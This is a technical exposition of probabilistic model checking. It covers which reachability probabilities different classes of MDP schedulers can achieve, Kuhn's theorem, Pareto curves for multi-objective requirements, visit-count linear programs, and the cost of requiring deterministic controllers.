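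The achievable sets of all classes have the same minimum and maximum, because MD schedulers attain both. It is therefore enough to consider MD schedulers when checking whether *every* scheduler reaches $T$ with probability exactly $q$, since this holds if and only if the minimum and maximum both equal $q$. If $q$ lies strictly between them, whether *some* scheduler reaches $T$ with probability exactly $q$ can depend on the class of schedulers.

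### Deterministic schedulers leave gaps

A finite MDP has finitely many MD schedulers, so they produce finitely many values. In the two-action example, where $\alpha$ leads to $t_1$ and $\beta$ to $t_2$, these values are 0 and 1. In Kwiatkowska's example with loops they are 2/3 and 1.

Deciding whether one of these values equals a given $q$ can be hard. Gerlach and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some MD scheduler reaches two targets with equal probability, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. In the MDP they construct for the proof, all schedulers reach one of the targets with the same probability, so the hard part is deciding whether an MD scheduler can reach the other with exactly that probability.

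The proof is a reduction from a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a graph with $n$ vertices has a path that starts at a given vertex and visits every vertex exactly once. Each vertex becomes a state of the MDP. Following an edge succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to a dead end. From any vertex, the scheduler can also jump straight to the target. An MD scheduler that returns to a vertex repeats the same loop until it falls into the dead end, so one that can reach the target never visits a vertex twice. If it follows $k$ edges before jumping, it reaches the target with probability $2^{-k}$. Some MD scheduler therefore produces the value $2^{-(n-1)}$ if and only if the required path exists.

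Deterministic schedulers with memory can produce further probabilities, because their choices can depend on earlier random outcomes. In Kwiatkowska's example, a scheduler that takes $b$ on the first visit to $s_0$ and $a$ on all later visits reaches the target with probability $0.5 + 0.25\cdot 1 = 0.75$, a value that neither MD scheduler produces.

But no deterministic scheduler, even one with unlimited memory, reaches the target with probability 0.8 or any other value between 0.75 and 0.933. If it takes $b$ first, its probability is at most 0.75. If it takes $a$ first, the system reaches the target before returning to $s_0$ with probability 0.8 and returns with probability 0.2. After a return, the probability of reaching the target is still at least 2/3, so the total is at least $0.8 + 0.2\cdot\tfrac23 \approx 0.933$.

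### When MR schedulers produce every value in between

An MR scheduler can produce 0.8 exactly. As the previous section showed, an MR scheduler that takes $a$ with probability $p$ has the value $(0.5+0.3p)/(0.75+0.05p)$, which equals 0.8 when $p = 5/13$, about 0.385. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the value passes through every number from 2/3 to 1.

The same is true of any finite MDP that reaches an absorbing state with probability 1 under every scheduler. An absorbing state is one that the system can never leave. We can treat target states as absorbing, along with states from which no scheduler can reach the target, because what happens after the system enters either kind of state does not affect the probability of reaching the target.

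To see why, fix an MR scheduler $\sigma$. Let the matrix $Q_\sigma$ contain the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states, and let the vector $b_\sigma$ contain the probability of moving from each of these states directly into the target. The reachability probabilities $x$ then satisfy $x = b_\sigma + Q_\sigma x$, so

$$x = (I - Q_\sigma)^{-1}\, b_\sigma .$$

The inverse exists because the system can't stay among the non-absorbing states forever, which means $Q_\sigma^n$ tends to 0 as $n$ grows. By Cramer's rule, each entry of $x$ is a quotient of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the denominator, $\det(I-Q_\sigma)$, is never 0. A small change in the action probabilities therefore makes only a small change in $x$.

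Let $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ be MD schedulers that attain the minimum and the maximum. For each $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, an MR scheduler can make a fresh random choice at every step, taking the action of $\sigma_{\max}$ with probability $\lambda$ and that of $\sigma_{\min}$ with probability $1-\lambda$. Its value changes continuously from the minimum at $\lambda=0$ to the maximum at $\lambda=1$, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value in between.

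Randomising in a single state is enough. Changing the actions of $\sigma_{\min}$ to those of $\sigma_{\max}$ one state at a time gives a sequence of MD schedulers whose values start at the minimum and end at the maximum. Either one of these schedulers has value exactly $q$, or two consecutive ones have values on either side of $q$. In the second case, the two schedulers differ in only one state, and mixing their actions there produces $q$. Solving a linear equation gives the mixing probability.

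The condition on absorbing states is sufficient but not necessary. If we give the two-action example a third action that waits in $s_0$, a scheduler can avoid both $t_1$ and $t_2$ for ever. MR schedulers still produce every value from 0 to 1, since they can ignore the new action.

### The stay-or-go example

A waiting action can also prevent MR schedulers from producing any intermediate probabilities. Ábrahám and colleagues show this with an MDP whose only choice is in $s_0$, where action $\alpha$ goes to the target $s_1$ with certainty and action $\beta$ stays in $s_0$. They ask whether some scheduler reaches $s_1$ with probability 0.5.

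The two MD schedulers give 1 and 0. An MR scheduler that takes $\alpha$ with probability $p$ is still in $s_0$ after $n$ steps with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is positive, this tends to 0, so the scheduler reaches the target with probability 1. If $p=0$, it never leaves. The value is therefore

$$x(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0,\\ 1 & \text{if } p > 0,\end{cases}$$

and MR schedulers produce exactly the same two values as MD schedulers. Allowing some tolerance does not help, since both values are 0.5 away from the required one.

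The value jumps at $p=0$ because there is no limit on the number of steps. With a limit of $k$ steps, the probability of reaching the target is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is continuous in $p$. For $p = 0.01$ it is 0.63 after 100 steps and 0.99996 after 1000. The system takes longer to leave on average when $p$ is smaller, but without a step limit it still reaches the target with probability 1 for every $p>0$.

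A deterministic scheduler with memory also fails. This system has no random events for the scheduler to react to, so it either takes $\alpha$ at some fixed step or never takes it.

A scheduler with both memory and randomisation can produce 0.5. Ábrahám and colleagues give one that uses a fair coin to choose between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the first step and takes $\beta$ on every later step. It needs two modes, one for the first step and one for all the others. If the coin selects $\alpha$, the system reaches the target at once, and otherwise it never does. If the coin instead selects $\alpha$ with probability $q$, the system reaches the target with probability $q$.

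In other models, MR schedulers can produce some intermediate values but not all of them. Suppose a state has a waiting action and two actions that leave it. One succeeds with probability 0.6, the other with probability 0.9, and failure leads to a dead end. If an MR scheduler gives leaving a positive probability, the overall success probability is a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.9. If it always waits, the success probability is 0. MR schedulers can therefore achieve exactly 0 and every value from 0.6 to 0.9.

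In any finite MDP, the achievable set of MR schedulers is a union of finitely many intervals, some of which may be single points. The actions with positive probability in each state determine which moves are possible and from which states the system can reach the target. As long as these actions keep positive probability, the value varies continuously with their probabilities and covers an interval. The value can jump only when the probability of an action becomes 0, and there are only finitely many ways to choose which actions have positive probability.

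### Tossing one coin before the run

General schedulers have no such gaps. Take two schedulers $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, toss a coin once before the run begins, and follow $\sigma_1$ for ever with probability $\lambda$ and $\sigma_2$ for ever with probability $1-\lambda$. This is a *convex combination* of the two schedulers. By the law of total probability,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{s_0}(\lozenge T) = \lambda \Pr\nolimits_{s_0}^{\sigma_1}(\lozenge T) + (1-\lambda)\Pr\nolimits_{s_0}^{\sigma_2}(\lozenge T).$$

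Let $\sigma_1$ be an MD scheduler that attains the maximum $v_{\max}$ and $\sigma_2$ one that attains the minimum $v_{\min}$. To produce a value $q$ between them, we set

$$\lambda = \frac{q - v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}.$$

General schedulers can therefore achieve every probability from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$. In Kwiatkowska's example, a probability of 0.8 requires $\lambda = (0.8-\tfrac23)/(1-\tfrac23) = 0.4$, slightly more than the 0.385 needed when the scheduler tosses a coin at every visit.

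The table shows the achievable sets in the four examples, where square brackets stand for an interval including its end points:

| Model | MD | Deterministic with memory | MR | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Kwiatkowska's example | 2/3 and 1 | some values, but none between 0.75 and 0.933 | [2/3, 1] | [2/3, 1] |
| Stay or go | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | [0, 1] |
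| Wait, or leave with success probability 0.6 or 0.9 | 0, 0.6 and 0.9 | 0, 0.6 and 0.9 | 0 and [0.6, 0.9] | [0, 0.9] |

This makes it much easier to check whether an exact value $q$ can be reached by general schedulers than by MD schedulers. A tool computes the minimum and maximum probabilities, both in polynomial time, and tests whether $q$ lies between them. Gerlach and colleagues also use convex combinations this way, but allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Some scheduler comes within $\varepsilon$ of $q$ exactly when $v_{\min}-\varepsilon \le q \le v_{\max}+\varepsilon$.

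To follow a convex combination of two MD schedulers, a controller has to remember one bit, the outcome of the coin toss. Gerlach and colleagues put this bit into the model instead in one of their proofs. They add a new initial state for the coin toss and record its outcome in the later states, which roughly doubles the size of the model. The convex combination is then an MR scheduler on the larger model that randomises only in the initial state.

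A single coin toss can also make a controller less sensitive to small errors. Suppose that in the stay-or-go example, each step spent waiting leads to a dead end with probability 0.01. Every scheduler now ends in an absorbing state, so MR schedulers produce every value from 0 to 1. The value of taking $\alpha$ with probability $p$ is

$$x(p) = \frac{p}{0.01 + 0.99p}.$$

To get 0.5, the scheduler needs $p = 1/101$, a little under 0.01. If a controller takes $\alpha$ with probability 0.02 instead, the value rises to 0.67. When a single coin is flipped before the run, an error of 0.01 in the coin's probability changes the value by at most 0.01.

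### Kuhn's theorem

A convex combination of two deterministic schedulers is a *mixed* strategy, as defined in the first section. Mixed strategies may also combine more than two. A general scheduler, which can randomise after each history, is a *behavioural* strategy. Kuhn's theorem states that for a player with *perfect recall*, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that produces the same probability distribution over runs, and vice versa. Perfect recall means that the player never forgets what it has observed or which actions it has taken. According to Randour, Kuhn proved the theorem for games on finite trees and Aumann extended it to infinite games.

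To turn a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, we ask at each step which deterministic schedulers the initial toss could have picked, given the actions so far. Call a scheduler *consistent* with a history $h$ if it would have taken every action in $h$. As *Different strokes in randomised strategies* explains, the behavioural strategy should take action $\alpha$ after $h$ with probability

$$\sigma(h)(\alpha) = \frac{\Pr(\text{the chosen scheduler is consistent with } h \text{ and takes } \alpha \text{ after } h)}{\Pr(\text{the chosen scheduler is consistent with } h)} .$$

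In the stay-or-go example, an initial coin can pick "always $\alpha$" or "always $\beta$" with probability 1/2 each. At the start, both schedulers are consistent with the empty record of actions, so the formula gives $\alpha$ probability 1/2. If the system is still in $s_0$ after one step, only "always $\beta$" remains consistent, and the formula gives $\beta$ probability 1 from then on. This is the scheduler that Ábrahám and colleagues describe.

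Any convex combination of two MD schedulers gives a behavioural strategy that randomises only once, in the first state where the two schedulers disagree. The action it takes there determines which scheduler it follows afterwards. The strategy needs at most three modes, one before the disagreement and one for following each scheduler.

Conversely, we can turn an MR scheduler into an equivalent mixed strategy by tossing all the coins before the run. In the stay-or-go example, the MR scheduler that tosses a fair coin at every step first takes $\alpha$ at step $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. An equivalent mixed strategy picks $k$ with this probability in advance, takes $\beta$ for $k-1$ steps and then takes $\alpha$. Kuhn's theorem does not conflict with the different results of the two kinds of coin toss, because the mixed strategy that matches an MR scheduler usually mixes many schedulers with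 memory, not just two MD schedulers.

### What finite memory changes

This mixed strategy has to choose among infinitely many deterministic schedulers. If it mixed only finitely many, either one of them would never leave $s_0$, and the system would stay there for ever with positive probability, or all of them would leave by some fixed step. The MR scheduler leaves with probability 1, but there is no fixed step by which it is certain to have left. It needs no memory, but the deterministic schedulers in the equivalent mixture need unboundedly many modes.

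*Different strokes in randomised strategies* proves the general result with an even simpler model with one state and two actions that both return to it. A scheduler that tosses a fair coin at every step gives each infinite sequence of actions probability 0. A mixture of finitely many deterministic schedulers gives at least one sequence positive probability, so it can't produce the same probabilities. With finite memory, schedulers that randomise only at the start are therefore strictly weaker than schedulers that randomise their actions.

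Any finite mixture of finite-memory deterministic schedulers has a finite-memory behavioural equivalent, but the memory can grow exponentially. The paper demonstrates this with an MDP in which the scheduler picks a secret number $m$ from 1 to $n$ at the start. The system then moves at random among the states $s_1,\ldots,s_n$ until it enters a final state. The scheduler takes a special action $a_m$ in $s_m$, a neutral action in the other numbered states, and $a_m$ again in the final state. It needs $n$ modes to remember $m$.

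A scheduler that randomises only its actions can't fix a number in advance. Each time it takes the neutral action in some $s_k$, it rules out $k$. In the final state it must choose evenly among the numbers that remain, so it has to remember them. This takes at least $2^n-1$ modes, which for $n=10$ is 1023 instead of 10.

A finite-memory scheduler can use randomness in three places: to choose its initial mode, to choose its actions and to update its mode. Randomising both the initial mode and the actions allows more distributions over runs than randomising the actions alone. For example, a scheduler in the stay-or-go model might toss a fair coin at the start to choose between staying for ever and tossing a fair coin at every step to decide whether to leave. To an observer who sees only the actions, the probability that it leaves at each step, given that it has not already left, is 1/4, then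 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. These probabilities never reach 0, but they shrink so quickly that the scheduler stays for ever with probability 1/2.

A scheduler with finitely many modes that randomises only its actions can't have both a positive probability of leaving a state at every step and a positive probability of staying there forever. It has only finitely many leaving probabilities, so the smallest is a lower bound for every step, and the scheduler eventually leaves with probability 1. If a scheduler can randomise its mode updates, also randomising either its initial mode or its actions is enough to produce every distribution that a finite-memory scheduler can produce.

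These differences concern the distribution over whole runs. A much simpler scheduler is enough to produce a single probability. The scheduler in the last example reaches the target with probability 1/2, and so does one that tosses a single coin to choose between "always $\alpha$" and "always $\beta$".

Main and Randour (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*. It applies to any payoff whose expected value is finite under every scheduler. This covers the probability of any event, which is the expected value of a payoff that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. To produce a given combination of $d$ expected payoffs, it is enough to choose at random, before the run, from at most $d+1$ deterministic schedulers. For one probability, that means at most two schedulers, and for reachability in a finite MDP both can be memoryless.

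## What changes when one controller must meet several requirements?

In the two-action example, suppose a controller must reach $t_1$ and $t_2$ with probability at least 0.5 each. The MD schedulers that always take $\alpha$ or always take $\beta$ each meet only one requirement, but a scheduler that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin meets both. Randour uses this example to show that a controller with several objectives may need randomisation. Memory cannot replace randomisation here because the controller chooses only once.

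We can draw each scheduler as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities of reaching $t_1$ and $t_2$. The MD schedulers give two points, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. An MR scheduler that takes $\alpha$ with probability $p$ gives $(p, 1-p)$, so the MR schedulers fill the line segment between these points. A scheduler meets both requirements if both its coordinates are at least 0.5, and the only such point on the segment is its midpoint. If both bounds were 0.4, any $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 would meet them, but the MD schedulers would still fail.

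If *every* scheduler has to meet both bounds, we can check each bound separately, and MD schedulers are enough. Some "for all" claims can't be split this way. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, consider conditional claims, which engineers use to verify a large system one component at a time. For example, if a component's input satisfies one property with probability at least $r_1$, then its output satisfies another with probability at least $r_2$. A scheduler refutes this claim if it meets the first bound and misses the second, so to check the claim we look for one scheduler that meets both of these requirements. In the two-action example, take the claim that every scheduler that reaches $t_1$ with probability at least 0.4 avoids $t_2$ with probability at least 0.9. The fair coin refutes this claim, although both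 MD schedulers satisfy it.

### The Pareto curve

Etessami and colleagues illustrate the trade-offs with a model that has three actions and two targets. Action $a_1$ reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second, while $a_2$ reaches the second with probability 0.8 and never reaches the first. Action $a_3$ reaches each target with probability 0.5. Randomising over the actions can achieve every pair of probabilities in the triangle with corners $(0.6, 0)$, $(0, 0.8)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$.

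One point *dominates* another if it is at least as high in every coordinate and higher in at least one. The *Pareto curve* consists of the achievable points that no other achievable point dominates. In this example it runs from $(0, 0.8)$ through $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.6, 0)$. No single action meets the requirements of probabilities of at least 0.3 and 0.6, but taking $a_3$ with probability 0.6 and $a_2$ with probability 0.4 gives $(0.3, 0.62)$.

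Deterministic schedulers achieve the corners of the curve, and only the points between the corners need randomisation. For each corner, we can choose weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ such that the weighted sum of the two probabilities is higher there than at any other achievable point. If the system can't leave a target once it has entered it, this sum is the expected value of a reward of $w_1$ for entering the first target and $w_2$ for entering the second. Because this is a single quantity to maximise, some MD scheduler attains the maximum, which occurs only at the corner.

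*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) turns this into an algorithm. It picks weights, finds the best scheduler for the weighted sum by value iteration, and records the point that scheduler produces. The maximum also gives a line that no achievable point lies beyond. With equal weights in the three-action example, the best action is $a_3$, and the maximum of 0.5 means that the two probabilities never add up to more than 1. The algorithm can then choose weights that give two known corners the same weighted sum. For $(0, 0.8)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, the weights 0.375 and 0.625 give both corners 0.5. The remaining action gives only 0.225, so the edge between the two corners belongs to the curve. On the paper's benchmarks, this method was up to 150 times faster than solving a linear program and could handle models more than ten times as large.

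Etessami and colleagues construct models with $n$ states and only two targets in which the number of corners on the Pareto curve grows like $n^{\log n}$. This is faster than any polynomial, so no polynomial-time algorithm can list all the corners. They also prove that an algorithm can approximate the curve in time polynomial in the size of the model and $1/\varepsilon$. It finds a set of achievable points such that every achievable vector is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times one of them in each coordinate.

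*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) handles models too large to store by drawing deterministic schedulers at random and estimating the point each one achieves by simulation. Mixtures of the sampled schedulers are also achievable, so the region between the points lies inside the true achievable set, up to a controlled statistical error. The method obtained useful curves for models too large for Storm, but it can't give an upper limit in finite time because the sample may have missed a better scheduler.

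### A linear program over visit counts

We can check one pair of bounds without computing the whole curve. A direct calculation is hard because reachability probabilities, such as $(0.5+0.3p)/(0.75+0.05p)$ in Kwiatkowska's example, are not linear in the scheduler's action probabilities. Etessami and colleagues therefore use different variables, $y_{s,\alpha}$, each of which is the expected number of times the system takes action $\alpha$ in state $s$ during the whole run.

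The system leaves each non-target state as often as it enters it, counting the start of the run as one entry into $s_0$. This gives one equation for each non-target state $s$:

$$\sum_{\alpha} y_{s,\alpha} = [s = s_0] + \sum_{s',\alpha'} \mathbf{P}(s',\alpha',s)\, y_{s',\alpha'},$$

where $[s=s_0]$ is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. If the system cannot leave the targets, the probability of reaching the target set $T_i$ is the expected number of moves into it, so the requirement becomes

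$$\sum_{t\in T_i}\sum_{s,\alpha} \mathbf{P}(s,\alpha,t)\, y_{s,\alpha} \ge r_i .$$

All these conditions are linear, and a linear program can find non-negative numbers that satisfy them in polynomial time. To get an MR scheduler from the solution, we divide each action's count by the total for its state:

$$\sigma(s,\alpha) = \frac{y_{s,\alpha}}{\sum_{\beta} y_{s,\beta}} .$$

If the total is 0, the system never visits the state and any choice will do.

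For a worked case, suppose that the dead end in Kwiatkowska's example is a maintenance mode. The controller has to reach the original target with probability at least 0.8 and the maintenance mode with probability at least 0.2. Let $y_a$ and $y_b$ be the counts for the two actions in $s_0$, and let $y_1$ be the count for the only action in $s_1$. The balance equation for $s_1$ is $y_1 = y_a + 0.5\,y_1$, so $y_1 = 2y_a$. The one for $s_0$ is

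$$y_a + y_b = 1 + 0.25\,y_b + 0.1\,y_1,$$

which simplifies to $0.8\,y_a + 0.75\,y_b = 1$. The requirements are $0.5\,y_b + 0.4\,y_1 \ge 0.8$ for the target and $0.25\,y_b \ge 0.2$ for the maintenance mode. The only solution is $y_a = 0.5$ and $y_b = 0.8$. The scheduler therefore takes $a$ with probability $0.5/1.3 = 5/13$, the value that the previous section found for a reachability probability of exactly 0.8.

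Schedulers with memory do no better in this setting. If their visit counts are finite, the counts satisfy the same equations, and dividing them as above gives an MR scheduler with the same probabilities. Infinite counts need a separate argument, because a scheduler may wait in some state for ever. Etessami and colleagues first remove all states from which no target is reachable. They then show that a scheduler can keep some chance of reaching a target without lowering any of the required probabilities. They prove that if some scheduler meets given lower bounds on the probabilities of reaching targets that the system cannot leave, then some MR scheduler does too.

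Infinite counts do not arise with discounted rewards, where each step has less weight than the one before. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) relies on a corresponding result for that setting, that schedulers that ignore the history can achieve every Pareto-optimal vector.

### When the controller also needs memory

MR schedulers may not be enough if the system can leave one target and go on to another. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example, simplified here. From the start, a robot can run an errand or go home. The errand takes it to state $A$, after which it returns to the start with probability 0.8 or breaks down on the way back with probability 0.2. Going home takes it to state $B$, where it stays. We want a high probability of visiting $A$ and a high probability of visiting $B$.

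| Scheduler | Visits $A$ | Visits $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always run the errand (MD) | 1 | 0 |
| Always go home (MD) | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin at every visit to the start (MR) | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Run the errand once, then go home | 1 | 0.8 |
| Toss a fair coin once: either run the errand first or go straight home | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An MR scheduler that chooses the errand with probability $p$ visits $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ with probability $(1-p)/(1-0.8p)$. It may choose the errand again after visiting $A$, which risks a breakdown for no benefit. If it must visit $B$ with probability at least 0.9, it can visit $A$ with probability at most 0.36. A randomised scheduler with memory can visit $A$ with probability 0.5 under the same requirement.

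The remedy is to record in the state which targets the system has already visited. This takes one bit per target, and an MR scheduler is again enough on the enlarged model. For $k$ targets there can be $2^k$ combinations of bits, and Delgrange and colleagues note that controllers sometimes need memory exponential in $k$. If the number of targets is fixed, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time.

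Memory can also be necessary when one requirement is to reach a target and another is to avoid it. In the stay-or-go example, suppose the system has to reach $s_1$ with probability at least 0.5 and stay in $s_0$ for ever with probability at least 0.5. As the previous section showed, the controller has to toss a coin once and remember the result. Etessami and colleagues give a similar example in which the system must visit each of two states infinitely often with positive probability. A controller can meet either requirement alone with probability 1, but it needs both memory and randomisation to meet the two together.

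The multi-objective method extends to properties of whole runs by combining the model with automata that track those properties, as in the single-objective case. The problem then becomes reaching several sets of end components. A scheduler with finite memory and randomisation is always enough, and for fixed properties the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model.

### How many states need a coin

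In a *constrained MDP*, we maximise the expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs within limits. For example, a radio might have to deliver as many messages as possible within an energy budget. Two lower bounds on probabilities also fit this form, since we can maximise one probability while keeping the other above its bound.

An optimal scheduler needs little randomisation. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ limits on long-run average costs, some optimal memoryless scheduler randomises in at most $K$ states. The proof assumes that under every MD scheduler the system has a single set of states that it eventually settles into and keeps revisiting. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar result for discounted rewards. With $M$ constraints, an optimal scheduler needs at most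 $M$ more actions in total than a deterministic one, which uses one per state.

If a linear program with $m$ equations has an optimal solution, it has one with at most $m$ non-zero variables. The visit-count program has one equation for each state that the system visits and one for each of the $K$ constraints. Every visited state needs at least one action with a non-zero count, so at most $K$ non-zero counts remain for additional actions, and at most $K$ states can have a random choice. With a million states and two requirements, one treated as the objective and the other as a constraint, a controller needs a random choice in at most one state, provided the states already record any history that the requirements depend on.

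*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses the general theory to derive the same limit for trial designs that adjust how patients are allocated to treatments as results come in.

### Choosing among deterministic schedulers before the run

The controller can also randomise once, before the run. By the theorem of Main and Randour from the previous section, a random choice among at most $d+1$ deterministic schedulers is then enough for $d$ expected payoffs. With two payoffs, three schedulers are enough because every point in a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. Points on the Pareto curve lie on the polygon's boundary, so two schedulers are enough for them.

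The theorem also covers many cases in which the achievable set is not a polygon. It requires expected values to be finite, which is true of all probabilities, discounted sums and long-run averages. However, the expected time to reach a target is infinite if the system might never get there. If expected values are always well defined but may be infinite, a finite mixture can come arbitrarily close to any achievable vector but may not match it exactly. The theorem does not cover payoffs that have no well-defined expected value, as is the case for some payoffs with both positive and negative weights.

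Part of the proof ranks the objectives in strict order of priority, so that a lower-ranked payoff matters only if the higher-ranked ones are equal. Main and Randour show that for every scheduler, some deterministic scheduler is at least as good in this ordering. They conclude that, for payoffs with finite expected values, randomisation is useful only for balancing the payoffs against each other. In *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, González Hernández and Villarreal (2009) had already shown a similar result for average costs, namely that with $m$ constraints, some mixture of at most $m+1$ deterministic schedulers is optimal.

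In Randour's example, a commuter combines memory with a coin toss of this kind. The commuter can cycle, which always takes the same time, or try to take the train, which is delayed with probability 3/4. After a delay, the commuter can try again or switch to the bicycle. The goals are to arrive within 40 minutes with high probability and to keep the average journey short. For illustration, suppose the bicycle takes 30 minutes, the train takes 10, and each failed attempt takes 5.

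| Plan | Arrives within 40 minutes | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Always cycle | 1 | 30 |
| Keep trying the train | 0.87 | 25 |
| Try the train twice, then cycle | 1 | 27.8 |
| Toss a fair coin between the last two plans | 0.93 | 26.4 |

Counting failed attempts is better than always cycling, because the commuter still arrives within 40 minutes but saves about two minutes on average. Memory can partly replace randomisation here. But the mixture in the last row gets the commuter there on time with probability above 0.9 and takes less than 27 minutes on average, which no deterministic plan can do. Nor can a randomised plan without memory. With these times, if the commuter decides at random before every attempt and keeps the average below 27 minutes, the probability of arriving on time stays below 0.87.

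### Why designers may still want a deterministic controller

Delgrange and colleagues give several practical reasons to avoid randomisation. Random choices make faults harder to reproduce and debug. Doctors are often reluctant to let chance decide a treatment, and manufacturers want all copies of a product to have the same design. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, adds the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and notes that predictable behaviour helps several agents to coordinate. A deterministic controller is also easier to certify, because an inspector has to check only one action for each state, or for each combination of state and memory.

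Tossing the coin before the run answers some of these objections. If the controller records the result, engineers can repeat its decisions exactly. But different copies would still behave differently, which remains a problem for the manufacturer. Individual runs can also still exceed a limit on an *expected* cost. Suppose a vehicle has fuel for 10 units of driving, and the controller chooses with equal probability between a route that uses 5 units and one that uses 15. The average is within the limit, but the vehicle runs out of fuel half the time. If every run has to stay within the limit, the specification should require this explicitly.

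Randour argues that deterministic and memoryless controllers are not always simple. A table with one action for each of millions of states may be harder to understand than a short program with a counter. The table is simpler by standard measures of memory because they count each value of the counter as a separate mode.

### What it costs to forbid randomisation

Some combinations of requirements cannot be met without randomisation. Suppose jobs of three types arrive with probabilities 2/12, 3/12 and 7/12, and each of two servers should receive the next job with probability at least 0.5. An MD scheduler assigns each type to one server. Its most even split sends the first two types to one server and the third to the other, so the first server receives the next job with probability only 5/12. A randomised scheduler can also send the first server one seventh of the third type, which raises its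 probability to exactly 0.5 and leaves 0.5 for the other.

With many job types, it can be hard even to tell whether a suitable deterministic assignment exists. This means checking whether some of the numbers 2, 3 and 7 add up to exactly half of their total, and for long lists of numbers this *subset sum* problem is NP-complete. Delgrange and colleagues use this construction to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an MD scheduler can meet two lower bounds on reachability probabilities. For general schedulers and a fixed number of bounds, the linear program solves the problem in polynomial time. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that finding an optimal deterministic scheduler for a constrained, discounted MDP is also NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of finding a closed route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once.

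For problems with a fixed number of steps and one constraint, McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds nearly optimal deterministic schedulers. The difficulty is that the amount a scheduler can afford to spend after one random outcome depends on what it would spend after the others. McMahan therefore reverses the problem and minimises the cost of earning a required expected reward. The state records the reward $v$ that the scheduler still has to earn. For each action $a$, the algorithm also sets a reward requirement $v_{s'}$ for every possible next state, such that

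$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \mathbf{P}(s,a,s')\,v_{s'} \ge v,$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. Rounding these requirements keeps their number manageable at the price of a small loss in reward. With more than one constraint, even approximating the optimum is intractable.

Delgrange and colleagues instead search for exact deterministic solutions with mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state and action, a variable that is either 0 or 1 records whether the scheduler takes that action. Other variables represent the resulting expected payoffs. They tested the method on 13 benchmarks, many of which had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ MD schedulers, too many to try one by one.

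The running time depended heavily on the structure of the model. For a drone-planning model with about 200,000 states and two objectives, the method approximated the deterministic Pareto curve to within 1% of each objective's range in 400 seconds. A job-scheduling model with three objectives and only 117 states took 2,042 seconds. At ten times the precision, the computation for the job-scheduling model exceeded the two-hour limit.

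A deterministic controller can recover part of what it loses if it is allowed some memory. Suppose one action leads to target $B$ with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start, and another leads to target $A$ with certainty. To reach $A$ with probability 1/1024 and $B$ with probability 1023/1024, an MR scheduler can take the second action with probability 1/2047 at each visit to the start. A deterministic scheduler can get the same result from the randomness in the model by taking the first action on the first ten visits and the second on the eleventh. Delgrange and colleagues use a similar example to show that the memory a deterministic controller needs can depend on the exact probabilities required, and can grow without limit even with two targets.

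In one benchmark, adding one bit of memory noticeably improved the available trade-offs. A bit that the controller could switch once, at a time it chose, worked better than bits recording which targets it had visited. If the controller could also have randomised, recording the visited targets would have been enough for the best possible result.

In reinforcement learning, designers can train a randomised policy and remove the randomness before deployment. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops training methods for this purpose and reports good results on constrained control tasks. Whether the resulting deterministic policy still meets its constraints depends on the task. In the two-action example, a policy must choose each action with probability 0.5 to meet both bounds of 0.5, and any deterministic replacement reaches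 one of the two targets with probability 0.

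## What changes when a branching-time formula must hold under one fixed scheduler?

The requirements in the previous section were lists of separate bounds, but PCTL formulas can also join bounds with "or" and nest them. Two different problems then arise for MDPs. In *model checking*, each $\mathsf{P}$ operator quantifies over all schedulers separately, as the first section explained. In *synthesis*, we fix one scheduler and evaluate the whole formula in its induced Markov chain.

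Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006), in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, warn against confusing the two. They show that randomisation can matter in synthesis with a formula that fits our two-action example:

$$\mathsf{P}_{>0}[\mathsf{X}\,t_1] \wedge \mathsf{P}_{>0}[\mathsf{X}\,t_2].$$

The formula means "$t_1$ is next with positive probability, and so is $t_2$". Neither MD scheduler satisfies it, because each gives one of the states probability 0. Every MR scheduler that takes $\alpha$ with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 does. A model checker rejects the formula because, for each operator, some scheduler gives probability 0. This rejection doesn't show whether a suitable controller exists.

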